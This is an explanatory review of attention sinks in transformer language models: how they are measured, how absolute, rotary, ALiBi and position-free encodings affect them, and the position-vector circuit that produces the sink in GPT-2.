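# Where attention sinks land under absolute, rotary, ALiBi and position-free encodings

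## Attention sinks, position encodings and how a sink is measured

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from most later tokens in many parts of a transformer language model, regardless of what the token means. It is usually the first token of the input, which in many models is a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token placed before the text.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run language models on text of unlimited length. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave almost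 the same result, 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens at the start, but their content hardly mattered.

Attention sinks occur in models that encode position in different ways, and in models that don't encode it at all, although position encoding is an obvious possible cause because the sink is nearly always at one particular position. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position, while Llama, Qwen and Mistral rotate vectors by an angle that grows with position. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, penalises distance, and some experimental models have no position encoding.

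### Attention in a four-token text

The text "The cat sat down" might split into four tokens, numbered 1 to 4. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned in training. The embedding is the token's starting hidden state, which is the vector the model holds for that token. The model then passes the hidden states through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Part of that output comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

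The attention step still follows Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every hidden state by three trained matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. To update "down", the head takes the dot product of its query with each key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length in coordinates. The results are the scores. The softmax function turns the scores s(i, j) of query i into positive weights that sum to one:

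weight(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The head's output for "down" is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights. The sum in the denominator stops at i because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose that in some head, call it head A, every query scores 3 against the key of "The" and 1 against any other key. For "down", exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 1 about 2.7, so "The" gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 3 × 2.7), or 0.71. The whole attention matrix of head A, rounded, looks like this:

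| Query | The (1) | cat (2) | sat (3) | down (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (1) | 1.00 | masked | masked | masked |
| cat (2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | masked | masked |
| sat (3) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | masked |
| down (4) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A lead of two points in the score is enough for one token to take most of the attention.

### Position encodings

The score as defined so far does not depend on a token's position, so most models add a position encoding. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares the common schemes. In the table, x is the token's embedding, t is its position, q and k are the query and key, and i and j are their positions. The table omits the scaling of the scores.

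| Scheme | Starting hidden state | Score | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal absolute | x + p(t), where p(t) = [sin ω₁t, cos ω₁t, sin ω₂t, cos ω₂t, …] | q·k | Add a fixed pattern of waves |
| Learned absolute | x + p(t), where training sets p(t) | q·k | Add one trained vector per position |
| Rotary (RoPE) | x | q R(j − i) k | Rotate queries and keys, so that only their distance matters |
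| ALiBi | x | q·k − m(i − j) | Subtract a penalty proportional to distance |
| NoPE | x | q·k | Add nothing |

The sinusoidal scheme uses frequencies ωₙ = 1/10000^(2(n−1)/d), where d is the length of the hidden state, so the wavelengths range from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the pair's frequency times the token's position. For a pair with frequency ω, the key of "The" at position 1 rotates by ω and the query of "down" at position 4 rotates by 4ω, which changes the angle between them by 3ω. The change would be the same at positions 101 and 104 because it depends only on the distance between the tokens.

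*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, whose slope m is fixed but differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes halve from 1/2 to 1/256. If head A had a slope of 1/2, the penalties for "down" would be 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weight on "The" would fall from 0.71 to 0.46. With a slope of 1/256, the weight would stay at 0.71.

The two absolute schemes change the hidden state, so position information can reach the queries, keys and values of every layer. Rotary encoding and ALiBi change only the score. As Press and colleagues point out, they add no position information to the values, and so none explicitly to a layer's output. Under rotary encoding, ALiBi or NoPE, the word "The" therefore starts with the same hidden state at position 1 as at position 50, and any difference in how the model treats the two must arise in its later computation.

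### Sinks and massive activations

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, count a token as a sink only if it receives a very large share of attention and carries little information. Examples include BOS tokens and punctuation in language models and patches of empty background in image models. The second condition excludes ordinary cases of heavy attention, such as when a head that identifies the subject of a sentence attends to position 1 because the subject is there.

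Sink tokens also commonly have very large values in a few coordinates of their hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. The largest in Llama-2-7B was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. In that model, massive activations occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

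In Llama-2-7B, massive activations emerged at the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward attention concentrated on the tokens that held them. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in that one hidden state, the model's average accuracy on five test sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on these values but hardly on how they vary from text to text, so they work like built-in constants stored at a token.

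### The sink rate

A large model has thousands of heads, and nobody can inspect them all by eye. Gu and colleagues proposed the measure that most later work uses. For each head, take the average weight that position k receives from itself and all later tokens, in a text of T tokens:

a(k) = [weight(k, k) + weight(k+1, k) + … + weight(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

The sink rate at position k is the share of heads, over all layers, in which a(k) exceeds a threshold ε, usually 0.3.

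In head A, "The" receives 1, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.71, so a(1) is 0.845. In head B, each token attends mostly to itself, and "The" receives 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so a(1) is 0.35. A model made of these two heads has a sink rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.3 and 50% at a threshold of 0.5.

Head B is clearly not a sink. It passes the lower threshold because the causal mask forces the first token to give itself a weight of 1, and in a four-token text that weight is one of only four values in the average. Even a head that spread its attention evenly would reach 0.52 on four tokens, but only 0.07 on 64. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) list this sensitivity to length among the limits of their results in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. Gu and colleagues saw it in real models, where the sink rate tended to fall as texts grew longer, more clearly so at stricter thresholds. They chose ε = 0.3 and T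 = 64 as a workable compromise and acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold.

Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink rate of 93.69% for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.97% for the same model at a threshold of 0.8, on different prompts. Results also differ at the same threshold. With the BOS token in place and a threshold of 0.3, Kiya and colleagues measured 98.33% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 64-token passages from Wikipedia, while Peng and colleagues measured 87.45% on web texts of up to 64 tokens. A ten-point difference between papers may therefore mean nothing, and comparisons within one paper, under one setup, are much more reliable.

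Su and colleagues describe a different rule, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the average total is always 1, and with that factor no token in a text of under 1,000 tokens could qualify.

The sink rate also combines all layers, which Peng and colleagues warn can hide where a change happens. In Llama-2-7B, for example, Xiao and colleagues found that the bottom two layers attend mainly to recent tokens and that heavy attention to the first token begins above them.

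### Why sinks are useful

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the text contains nothing the head responds to. Xiao and colleagues proposed that the surplus weight goes to the initial tokens because almost every later token can attend to them, which makes them easy to train as attention sinks.

The surplus does little harm if the sink's value vector is small. In head A, the output for "down" is 0.71 times the value of "The" plus about 0.10 times each of the others. If the value of "The" is close to zero, the head adds about a tenth of each remaining value to the hidden state, instead of the quarter that even weights would add. If "The" had a higher score, the head would add almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

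Barbero and colleagues show a head in Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in the text, so the head barely changes the hidden state.

Gu and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on the sum-to-one rule by training small models, of about 60 million parameters, with and without it. The sink rate was 18.18% with softmax and 0.44% with sigmoid weights, which need not sum to one. The sigmoid model also predicted text slightly better. For the measurement, they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one. When they made the weights sum to one during training as well, the sink rate rose to 30.24%. This is strong evidence that normalisation contributes to sinks, but it does not explain why one token rather than another becomes the sink.

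Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also form because they slow over-mixing. Each attention step averages information across tokens, and over many layers or long texts this can make the hidden states too similar to be useful. In Gemma 7B, replacing a single word changed the other tokens' hidden states far more when the BOS token was missing, although some of that change may come from running the model on input in an unfamiliar format.

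Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax models need a sink for some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger position. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention without normalisation can solve the same task with no weight on the BOS token.

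### Recognising the first token and reaching it from a distance

Ran-Milo's proof assumes that each input vector has a coordinate that equals one for the BOS token and zero for all others, which marks the first token. A real model has to work out which token comes first. It must also make later tokens give the first one a high attention score, however far away they are. A position encoding can help with one of these tasks while hindering the other.

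Kiya and colleagues distinguish three things that set the first token apart for the model: the BOS token that often comes first, the position encoding, and the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. GPT-2's encoding labels the position directly, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to the learned vector for position 1. Rotary encoding, ALiBi and NoPE don't provide such a label, but under the mask the first token's attention output still consists only of its own value. The mask also gives the softmax of query i exactly i terms in its denominator. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that this leaks absolute position into a rotary model whose scores depend only on distance.

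How easily later tokens can keep attending to the first token depends partly on how the encoding treats distance. With absolute vectors or NoPE, the score contains no explicit distance term. Rotary encoding turns a query at position 5,000 relative to the first key by an angle of 4,999 times each frequency, which is nearly 800 full circles for the fastest pair of coordinates. With ALiBi, a head of slope 1/2 subtracts about 2,500 points from the score over the same distance, far more than a two-point lead like the one in head A can offset.

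## Six encodings trained under one recipe

Gu and colleagues trained six small models that differed only in how they encoded position, and all six developed an attention sink at the first position. If the encoding created the sink, changing it should have removed or moved the sink. Released models such as GPT-2, Llama and BLOOM are a poor test of this because they also differ in size, training data and much else.

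### Design and results

The models are scaled-down versions of Llama 2, with 10 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings. Gu and colleagues trained each one on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Training ran for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or roughly four passes through the data.

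The training text was cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens without regard to where documents began, so almost any token could come first. The sink rate was measured on 100 texts of 64 tokens with no BOS token, using a threshold of 0.3. A high rate at position 1 therefore can't be due to one special token that always appears there.

Five of the encodings are described above. The sixth is the relative encoding of T5, an older Google model. This encoding adds a number to each score, and the number depends on the distance between query and key. It groups distances into 32 buckets, with one for each short distance and wider ones for longer distances.

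| Encoding | Sink rate at position 1 | Average number of sink heads, out of 80 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 18.18% | 14.5 | 3.73 |
| NoPE | 20.35% | 16.3 | 3.81 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 16.6 | 3.71 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 32.73% | 26.2 | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.13% | 26.5 | 3.79 |
| T5-style relative | 35.53% | 28.4 | 5.45 |

Validation loss measures prediction error on text outside the training set, and lower is better.

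Most importantly, the model with no position encoding (NoPE) still developed a sink at the first position, so a sink can form without one. ALiBi's distance penalty didn't prevent a sink either, although texts of 64 tokens are a mild test. In the head with the smallest slope, 1/256, the penalty lowers the first token's attention score by only a quarter of a point at the end of such a text. At the full training length of 2,048 tokens, it would lower the score by 8 points.

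The comparison covers position 1 only, so it can't reveal whether some of the models had further sinks elsewhere.

### How far the rates reflect the encoding

Gu and colleagues conclude that the encoding does not affect whether a sink emerges. It may still affect the sink's strength, since the rates range from 18% to 36%.

The highest sink rate is the least trustworthy, because the model that produced it, which uses relative encoding, hardly learned to predict text. Its loss of 5.45 corresponds to a perplexity of about 233, against 42 for the rotary model. Models that train this badly normally have weak sinks. Gu and colleagues raised the rotary model's weight decay (a training penalty that keeps parameters small) until its loss reached 5.24, and its sink rate fell to 0.01%.

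The formula in the paper's appendix may explain why the relative model differs. T5 learns a separate number for each bucket, but the printed formula adds the bucket number itself, which grows with distance. A token ten positions back would score ten points higher than the current token, enough to multiply its weight by about 22,000. Even if every token had the same content, position 1 would receive an average weight of about 0.23 in a 64-token text, compared with 0.07 under even attention. If the code matches the formula, the bias shifted attention from recent tokens to distant ones, which would explain both the poor predictions and the high sink rate. In any case, the 35.53% sink rate is not good evidence about T5's own encoding.

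For the other five models, the main gap in the evidence is that the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Some idea of the variation comes from other experiments in the paper, in which Gu and colleagues kept rotary encoding and changed one other setting at a time:

| Setting changed | Values tried | Range of sink rates |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.25 to 2 million tokens | 16.19% to 18.18% |
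| Activation function in the feed-forward network | Six functions | 13.88% to 18.18% |
| Number of heads per layer | 1 to 8 | 10.68% to 19.50% |
| Learning rate, at 20,000 steps | 0.0001 to 0.0008 | 2.90% to 32.23% |
| Weight decay | 0 to 1 | 15.20% to 41.08% |

Rotary encoding, NoPE and ALiBi are within 2.6 points of each other, a difference of about two heads out of 80. Gu and colleagues treat a two-point variation across batch sizes as no effect, and by that standard there is little reason to rank these three encodings.

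The two models with absolute vectors are 12 to 15 points higher, and this difference is more likely to be real. Their rates are within half a point of each other, despite separate training runs and different kinds of position vector. Still, if the order of the five models were random, these two would come out on top one time in ten. Doubling the learning rate also raised the rotary model from 18.18% to 32.23%. All six models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some encodings better than others. Separating the effect of the encoding from that of the learning rate would require training each encoding several times at several learning rates.

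The order doesn't carry over to released models. With the same threshold and text length, Gu and colleagues measured 77.00% for GPT2-XL, which uses learned absolute vectors, and higher values for three models with rotary encoding: 92.47% for Llama-2-7B, 97.49% for Mistral-7B and 99.02% for Llama-3-8B. GPT2-XL is much smaller than the others, and size probably matters, since a model with 1 billion parameters that Gu and colleagues trained themselves reached 45.11%. Absolute vectors could still have an effect in small models, but a ranking at 60 million parameters is a poor guide to large ones.

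### One sink, several or two

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that the encoding strongly influences what pattern of sinks a model develops. In their account, sink tokens are reference points by which the model orients its other vectors, much as an origin anchors a coordinate system. They analysed released models on up to 500 Wikipedia sentences about science and mathematics, each 6 to 50 tokens long, and sorted the models into three groups:

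| Pattern | Models | Encoding, as Ruscio and colleagues describe it | Main targets of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia | Standard rotary | The BOS token, with 30–40% |
| Distributed | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | Rotary with smaller angles | Several tokens, with 10–15% each |
| Bidirectional | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | Absolute vectors | The first token in early layers, the last token in later ones |

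They compare one model from each group in most detail:

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads specialised in particular tokens | 120 | 7 | 77 |
| Top token and degree of specialisation | BOS, 100% | Comma, 65.4% | Start or end token, 100% |
| Reference tokens, mean (maximum) | 1.00 (2) | 1.23 (8) | 1.60 (10) |
| Concentration of attention in sinks | 82.93% | 69.92% | 66.86% |

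The last row uses a relative cut-off, the 80th percentile of attention weights, so its figures are not comparable with sink rates.

The second anchor in BERT is weak evidence about absolute vectors, because the third group differs from the others in more than its encoding. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are encoders, which have no causal mask, so every token can attend to the last one. Their inputs also have a special token at each end. In a decoder such as Llama or GPT-2, the last token can receive attention only from itself, so it can't become a sink for the rest of the text, whatever the encoding. Ruscio and colleagues tested no decoder with absolute vectors, but Gu and colleagues trained two, and both developed sinks at the first position.

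The comparison between Llama and Qwen is fairer, since both are decoders with rotary encoding. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the difference to the first token's rotation angle, which is zero when positions are counted from zero. They argue that this gives the first token an advantage, which smaller angles weaken. But rotary scores depend only on the distance between tokens, with or without the scaling, so the first token's own angle gives it no advantage. Kiya and colleagues also found that giving the first key a different rotation hardly affected its sink rate.

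A simpler explanation is the BOS token. Kiya and colleagues note that the Llama and Mistral models they studied add one automatically, while their Qwen and Pythia models don't. A search for heads that favour one particular token will easily find the sink if every text starts with the same token. If the first word varies, the search can miss a sink at position 1 and pick up a few heads that attend to commas.

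Pythia supports this explanation. Ruscio and colleagues class it with Llama, but their measurements of it look more like those of Qwen. Pythia's top token is "the", with a specialisation of 31% to 42% depending on model size, and at most four heads are specialised. Persistence, a measure of how stable the clusters in the attention pattern are, rises from early to late layers in Llama but falls in Qwen and Pythia. If the scaling of the angles caused the distributed pattern, Pythia should resemble Llama.

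Measurements by position also suggest one dominant sink. Kiya and colleagues found that, without a BOS token, the sink rate at position 1 was 81.73% for Qwen2-7B and 73.37% for Pythia-1B. Ruscio and colleagues studied the later Qwen2.5 models, so the match isn't exact. But most heads in Qwen2-7B pass the threshold of 0.3, and a head that gave 10–15% of its attention to each of several tokens would not.

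Even in Ruscio and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B differs less from Llama than the labels suggest. It has 1.23 reference tokens on average, so one token usually dominates. The concentration of attention in sinks differs most in the early layers, where it is 49% for Qwen2.5-7B and 83% for Llama-3.2-3B, but is similar in the middle layers, at 78% and 80%. All seven of Qwen's specialised heads are in the first layer.

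The statistic that Ruscio and colleagues call the most reliable signature of a distributed pattern doesn't separate the groups either. They treat attention as a network, in which two tokens are linked if the attention weight between them exceeds a cut-off, and correlate how well connected the network is with how centralised it is. As the cut-off rises, the correlation changes from −0.46 to +0.61 in Qwen2.5-7B. It also changes sign in Llama-3.2-3B, from −0.95 to +0.34, and in Mistral-7B, from −0.78 to +0.59.

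The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gu and colleagues asked whether position 1 becomes a sink, and Ruscio and colleagues asked how attention is spread over all the tokens that might be sinks. Both answers could be right if the encoding changed only the secondary sinks. But only Gu and colleagues varied the encoding while holding everything else fixed. The differences that Ruscio and colleagues found between models may well be real, particularly in the early layers, but their comparison can't show that the encoding caused them.

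### Larger models

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares attention maps from five larger released models with different encodings, but gives no sink rates for them. On ordinary text, GPT-2, Llama 2 and BLOOM have a sink at the first token. The exception is Transformer-XL, an older model with a relative encoding, whose sinks are at punctuation marks and other special tokens.

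Fu and colleagues attribute this to how Transformer-XL was trained. The model processes text in blocks and keeps the previous block's hidden states, so the first token of a block can usually attend to earlier tokens, unlike the first token in an ordinary decoder. The causal mask could therefore explain the exception at least as well as the encoding could.

There still appears to be no controlled comparison of sink rates at a larger scale, although suitable models exist. The McGill-NLP group has released three 1.3-billion-parameter models, one each with NoPE, rotary encoding and ALiBi. They are about 20 times as large as Gu and colleagues' models, and testing them could show whether the sink rates of the three encodings stay as close as they are at 60 million parameters.

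## GPT-2: a sink attached to the first position vector

In GPT-2, the attention sink follows the trained vector that the model adds to the embedding at position 1. Each position's vector p(t) is separate from the token, so a researcher can replace the vector at position 1 without changing the tokens or their order.

### Exchanging position vectors in GPT2-XL

Gu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, on inputs that each repeated one random token from start to end. The tokens in such an input all have the same embedding, so only the position vectors distinguish them when they enter the first layer. GPT2-XL still had a sink rate of 62.28% at position 1, whereas the Llama and Mistral models in the same test had no sink there.

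Gu and colleagues changed the position vectors in two ways. In a replacement, position 1 gets a copy of p(t) and position t keeps its own vector. In a swap, the two positions exchange vectors.

| Position t | Replacement: sink rate at position 1 | Swap: sink rate at position 1 | Swap: sink rate at position t |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.28% | 62.28% | not given |
| 5 | 0.20% | 1.44% | 57.63% |
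| 10 | 2.36% | 3.73% | 54.48% |
| 15 | 7.73% | 6.78% | 52.81% |
| 20 | 10.63% | 8.95% | 51.70% |
| 25 | 10.97% | 9.42% | 51.13% |

Before any change, about 750 of the model's 1,200 heads had a sink at position 1. Replacing p(1) with p(5) reduced that to about two, and position 5 didn't become a sink either (its sink rate was 0.00%). Swapping the two vectors, which put p(1) at position 5, moved the sink there almost intact.

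Replacing p(1) with p(5) almost removes the sink at position 1, but replacing it with p(25) leaves one in about 11% of heads. Gu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The swaps also test whether a sink needs the unmixed attention output that the causal mask guarantees at position 1. A token at position 5 can attend to five tokens, so its output is mixed, but it still becomes the sink. Repeated tokens make this an easy test, though, because the five value vectors come from the same word and averaging them may change little. Experiments on ordinary text in a smaller GPT-2 give better evidence.

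### The four parts of an attention score

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the first position vector attracts attention in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Their explanation starts from a detail of GPT-2 that the four-token example above left out. Each head adds a trained constant vector, known as a bias, to every query, and another to every key. With x for a token's hidden state, W for the trained matrices and b for the biases, the query and key are:

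q(i) = x(i) W_q + b_q

k(j) = x(j) W_k + b_k

Multiplying them out gives a score with four terms:

s(i, j) = x(i)W_q · x(j)W_k + x(i)W_q · b_k + b_q · x(j)W_k + b_q · b_k

| Term | Depends on | Can it favour one token over another? |
|---|---|---|
| x(i)W_q · x(j)W_k | Both tokens | Yes |
| x(i)W_q · b_k | The attending token only | No |
| b_q · x(j)W_k | The attended token only | Yes, by the same amount for every query |
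| b_q · b_k | Neither token | No |

The second and fourth terms add the same amount to every score in a row of the attention matrix. Softmax cancels that amount, so only the other two terms can create a sink.

The query-bias term, b_q · x(j)W_k, is particularly suited to producing a sink because it raises or lowers the score of token j regardless of which token is attending. In head A of the earlier example, a query-bias term two points higher for "The" than for the other words would be enough to produce the sink.

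Ran-Milo and colleagues computed this term on 300 inputs, each cut to 40 tokens: 100 film-review sentences, 100 mathematical word problems and 100 programming tasks. They looked at layers 4 to 11, because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last. Across the heads in those layers, the values were clearly higher for position 1 than for any other position.

### How the position vector produces the large term

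The query-bias term is large at position 1 because of what the first layer does to p(1). The layer's feed-forward network receives a mixture of word and position information. To isolate the position part, Ran-Milo and colleagues apply the network, F, to the position vector alone and add the vector itself:

E(t) = p(t) + F(p(t))

They call E(t) the effective positional encoding. It is an approximation because the network is non-linear, so its response to a word plus a position isn't the sum of its responses to each. To check it, they ran the network on each token with and without the position vector and compared the difference with E(t). The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 1. That check left out the first layer's attention and normalisation. With both included, the similarity at position 1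 fell to 0.76, so E(1) captures most but not all of the position signal.

Most of the 768 coordinates of E(1) are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations of this kind at GPT-2's first token, and Ran-Milo and colleagues trace them to p(1).

Normalisation then removes most of the remaining information about the word. Before each attention step, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the hidden state's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Dial (2025), in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, found that coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first position. If the other 767 coordinates are small, the standard deviation is about 108. Dividing by it reduces the large value to about 28 and an ordinary value of 1 to about 0.01. The key at position 1 therefore depends on a few coordinates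 and hardly at all on which word is there.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported the result in *All Bark and No Bite*, two years before Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink. They compared GPT-2's hidden states on Wikipedia text and found that, in layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at position 1 was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions. This fits the account but doesn't prove that the position vector is responsible, because Peng and colleagues found a similar convergence in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no position vectors.

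The last step is in the key weights. The query-bias term can be written as a sum over the coordinates d of the hidden state:

b_q · x(j)W_k = x(j)[1] g[1] + x(j)[2] g[2] + … + x(j)[768] g[768]

Here g[d], the product of the query bias with the key weights for coordinate d, sets how strongly that coordinate affects the score. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that g tends to be much larger at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 than elsewhere. The key computed from E(1) points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from the other effective encodings point away from it. Position information therefore raises the score of position 1 and lowers the scores of the others.

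### What happens when parts of the circuit are changed

The evidence so far is correlational. To test the causes, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran ten versions of GPT-2, including an unmodified baseline. They measured the average attention from tokens 21 to 40 to position 1, across all heads in layers 4 to 11. Even attention would give a value of 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
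|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Use p(2) at position 1 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the embedding of the first (BOS) token to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Swap the directions of E(1) and E(2) after the first feed-forward network | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the directions of p(1) and p(2) after the first feed-forward network | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
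| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Set the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Deleting the first token's embedding makes almost no difference to the sink, but changing its position vector removes the sink completely, leaving the first position with less attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly. The first token still attends only to itself after this change, so its attention output is still unmixed with information from other tokens. In a trained GPT-2, an unmixed output is therefore not enough to produce a sink, even on ordinary text.

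The two changes to the key weights show that the massive coordinates in particular matter, since three random ones have no effect. Dial's experiment on coordinate 447 also supports this, though it used one short prompt. Slightly increasing that coordinate at position 1, after normalisation, raised attention to the first token in 99.9% of combinations of head and attending position in layers 4 to 11.

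Ran-Milo and colleagues also conclude that transplanting the position signal moves the sink. The figure of 0.035 shows that position 1 loses attention, but not whether position 2 gains it. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the sink moves, because they measured sink rates at both positions in GPT2-XL.

### Why the two swaps give different results

Gu and colleagues found that the sink moved when they swapped position vectors. One row of the table seems to contradict this, since swapping the directions of p(1) and p(2) in the smaller model left attention at 0.557.

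The experiments intervene at different stages. Gu and colleagues exchange the vectors at the input, before any layer has processed them. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave the input alone and edit the output of the first feed-forward network. Call this output m(1) at position 1 and m(2) at position 2, and let u(1) and u(2) be vectors of length one in the directions of p(1) and p(2). The edit first measures how far m(1) extends along u(1):

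α = m(1) · u(1)

It then exchanges that amount between the two positions:

m(1) becomes m(1) − α u(1) + α u(2)

m(2) becomes m(2) + α u(1) − α u(2)

By this stage, the network has already converted p(1) into massive activations. The edit removes only the output's component along p(1)'s original direction, so the massive activations can stay in place. When u(1) and u(2) are instead the directions of E(1) and E(2), the same edit removes the massive activations from position 1, and the sink there disappears.

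The results are therefore compatible. When Ran-Milo and colleagues used p(2) at position 1 in the input, their result agreed with those from Gu and colleagues' replacements. Their swap of the raw directions shows that later layers depend on the processed signal, but it is not evidence against the importance of p(1) as the source of that signal. The swap may also be a weak test, because it changes very little if α is small, and Ran-Milo and colleagues do not report α.

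### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Removing the query biases leaves attention at 0.251, about seven times the even level, so something else must also favour position 1. It is probably the first term of the score, which compares the content of the two tokens. If all queries share a component, it acts like an extra query bias. Two findings suggest that they do: Timkey and van Schijndel found that hidden states at different positions are fairly similar, with an average similarity of 0.623, and Dial found that nearly all queries from layer 4 onward had a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447. Removing the shared component together with the biases would test this explanation.

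The sink that survives without the three key coordinates may have a different cause. After normalisation, the other coordinates at position 1 are tiny, so deleting the three large ones leaves little more than the key bias. The query-bias term for position 1 would then be close to zero. But the position signals at other positions push their scores below zero, so position 1 could still score highest, though neither paper tests this.

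The role of the feed-forward networks is also unsettled. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the massive activations to the first layer and say that later networks process the position vector similarly but more weakly. Dial traces the jump in coordinate 447 to the feed-forward network in layer 2. Both could be right if the first network marks the token and a later one amplifies the mark. The experiment that skips all the networks can't settle this because it doesn't test the layers separately. Skipping them also leaves half the attention in place, but it damages the model so much that the remaining attention is hard to interpret.

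Attention at position 1 is 0.099 when all position vectors are removed, higher than the 0.017 when only the first is replaced. Without position vectors, only the causal mask distinguishes position 1 from the rest. The remaining 0.099 could therefore come from a weak second mechanism that relies on the mask, or from running GPT-2 on input unlike anything in its training.

The size of the massive activations doesn't seem essential for the sink. Dial trained a GPT-2 in which a learned vector replaced the first token's hidden state after every feed-forward network. The values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still gave it substantial attention. This is possible because normalisation preserves the proportions between coordinates and discards their overall scale.

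All of these circuit experiments used the smallest GPT-2. The sink also depends on p(1) in GPT2-XL, but the results do not show that the larger model uses the same coordinates or relies as much on its query biases.

### Why other models need a different circuit

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that GPT-2's circuit can't be the general explanation of attention sinks, because sinks still form in models that lack any one of its parts. Many architectures have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues' NoPE model has no position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite Hong and Lee (2025), who found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks. Sinks must therefore be able to form during training through different mechanisms, depending on which parts a model has.

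An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this in GPT-2. They trained one GPT-2 normally and another with an extra trained key and value in every head, available to all tokens. The second model directed most of its attention to the extra key and developed no massive activations, although it had the same kind of position vectors. After 50,000 training steps, the two models predicted text equally well. However, when the extra key and value were fixed at zero instead of trained, massive activations still appeared.

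The argument shows that other models can't use exactly the same parameters, but parts of their circuits could still be the same. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* acknowledges in a footnote that a feature that is constant across hidden states could replace a missing query bias. Later layers might then work much as they do in GPT-2, where a few very large coordinates at the first token draw attention from most queries.

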